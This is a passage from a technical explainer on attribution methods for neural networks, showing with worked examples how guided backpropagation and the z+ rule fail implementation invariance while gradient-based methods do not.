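Whether the result also applies to the original network depends on the attribution method. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) argues that networks computing the same function should get the same heat map, a property it calls implementation invariance. It also requires a nonzero score for any feature that changes the prediction, and finds that most known methods violate at least one of these requirements. The gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients are implementation invariant because they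 depend only on the function and its derivatives.

Guided backpropagation is not implementation invariant. Compare the networks

2 · ReLU(a) + 2.5 · ReLU(b) and 3 · ReLU(a) − ReLU(a) + 2.5 · ReLU(b),

where the second contains two copies of the neuron for a. They compute the same function, and at a = b = 1 both have the gradient (2, 2.5). Guided backpropagation gives (2, 2.5) for the first network. In the second, it blocks the negative signal and gives (3, 2.5), which reverses the ranking. The z⁺ rule also reverses it, from (2, 2.5) to about (2.45, 2.05). A theorem about either method on one network therefore need not hold on the other.

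The networks must give the same outputs for all inputs near the one being explained, including inputs that never occur in practice. If Tracr multiplied its match scores by 50 instead of 100, the transformer would give nearly the same output for every text. But the gradient × input scores at the attention head would fall to 6.5 and −6.25, because the two versions behave differently for vectors between those that real texts produce. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark that uses hand-built networks for molecules, examines differing implementations as one way a test network's design affects the results.

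Removing batch normalization and retraining, or setting a trained network's biases to zero, changes the function the network computes. Such experiments can identify the component that causes a failure, but the resulting heat maps apply to the modified network. After rewriting a network without changing its function, a developer can compute heat maps for both versions. If they differ, the theorem applies only to the rewritten network.
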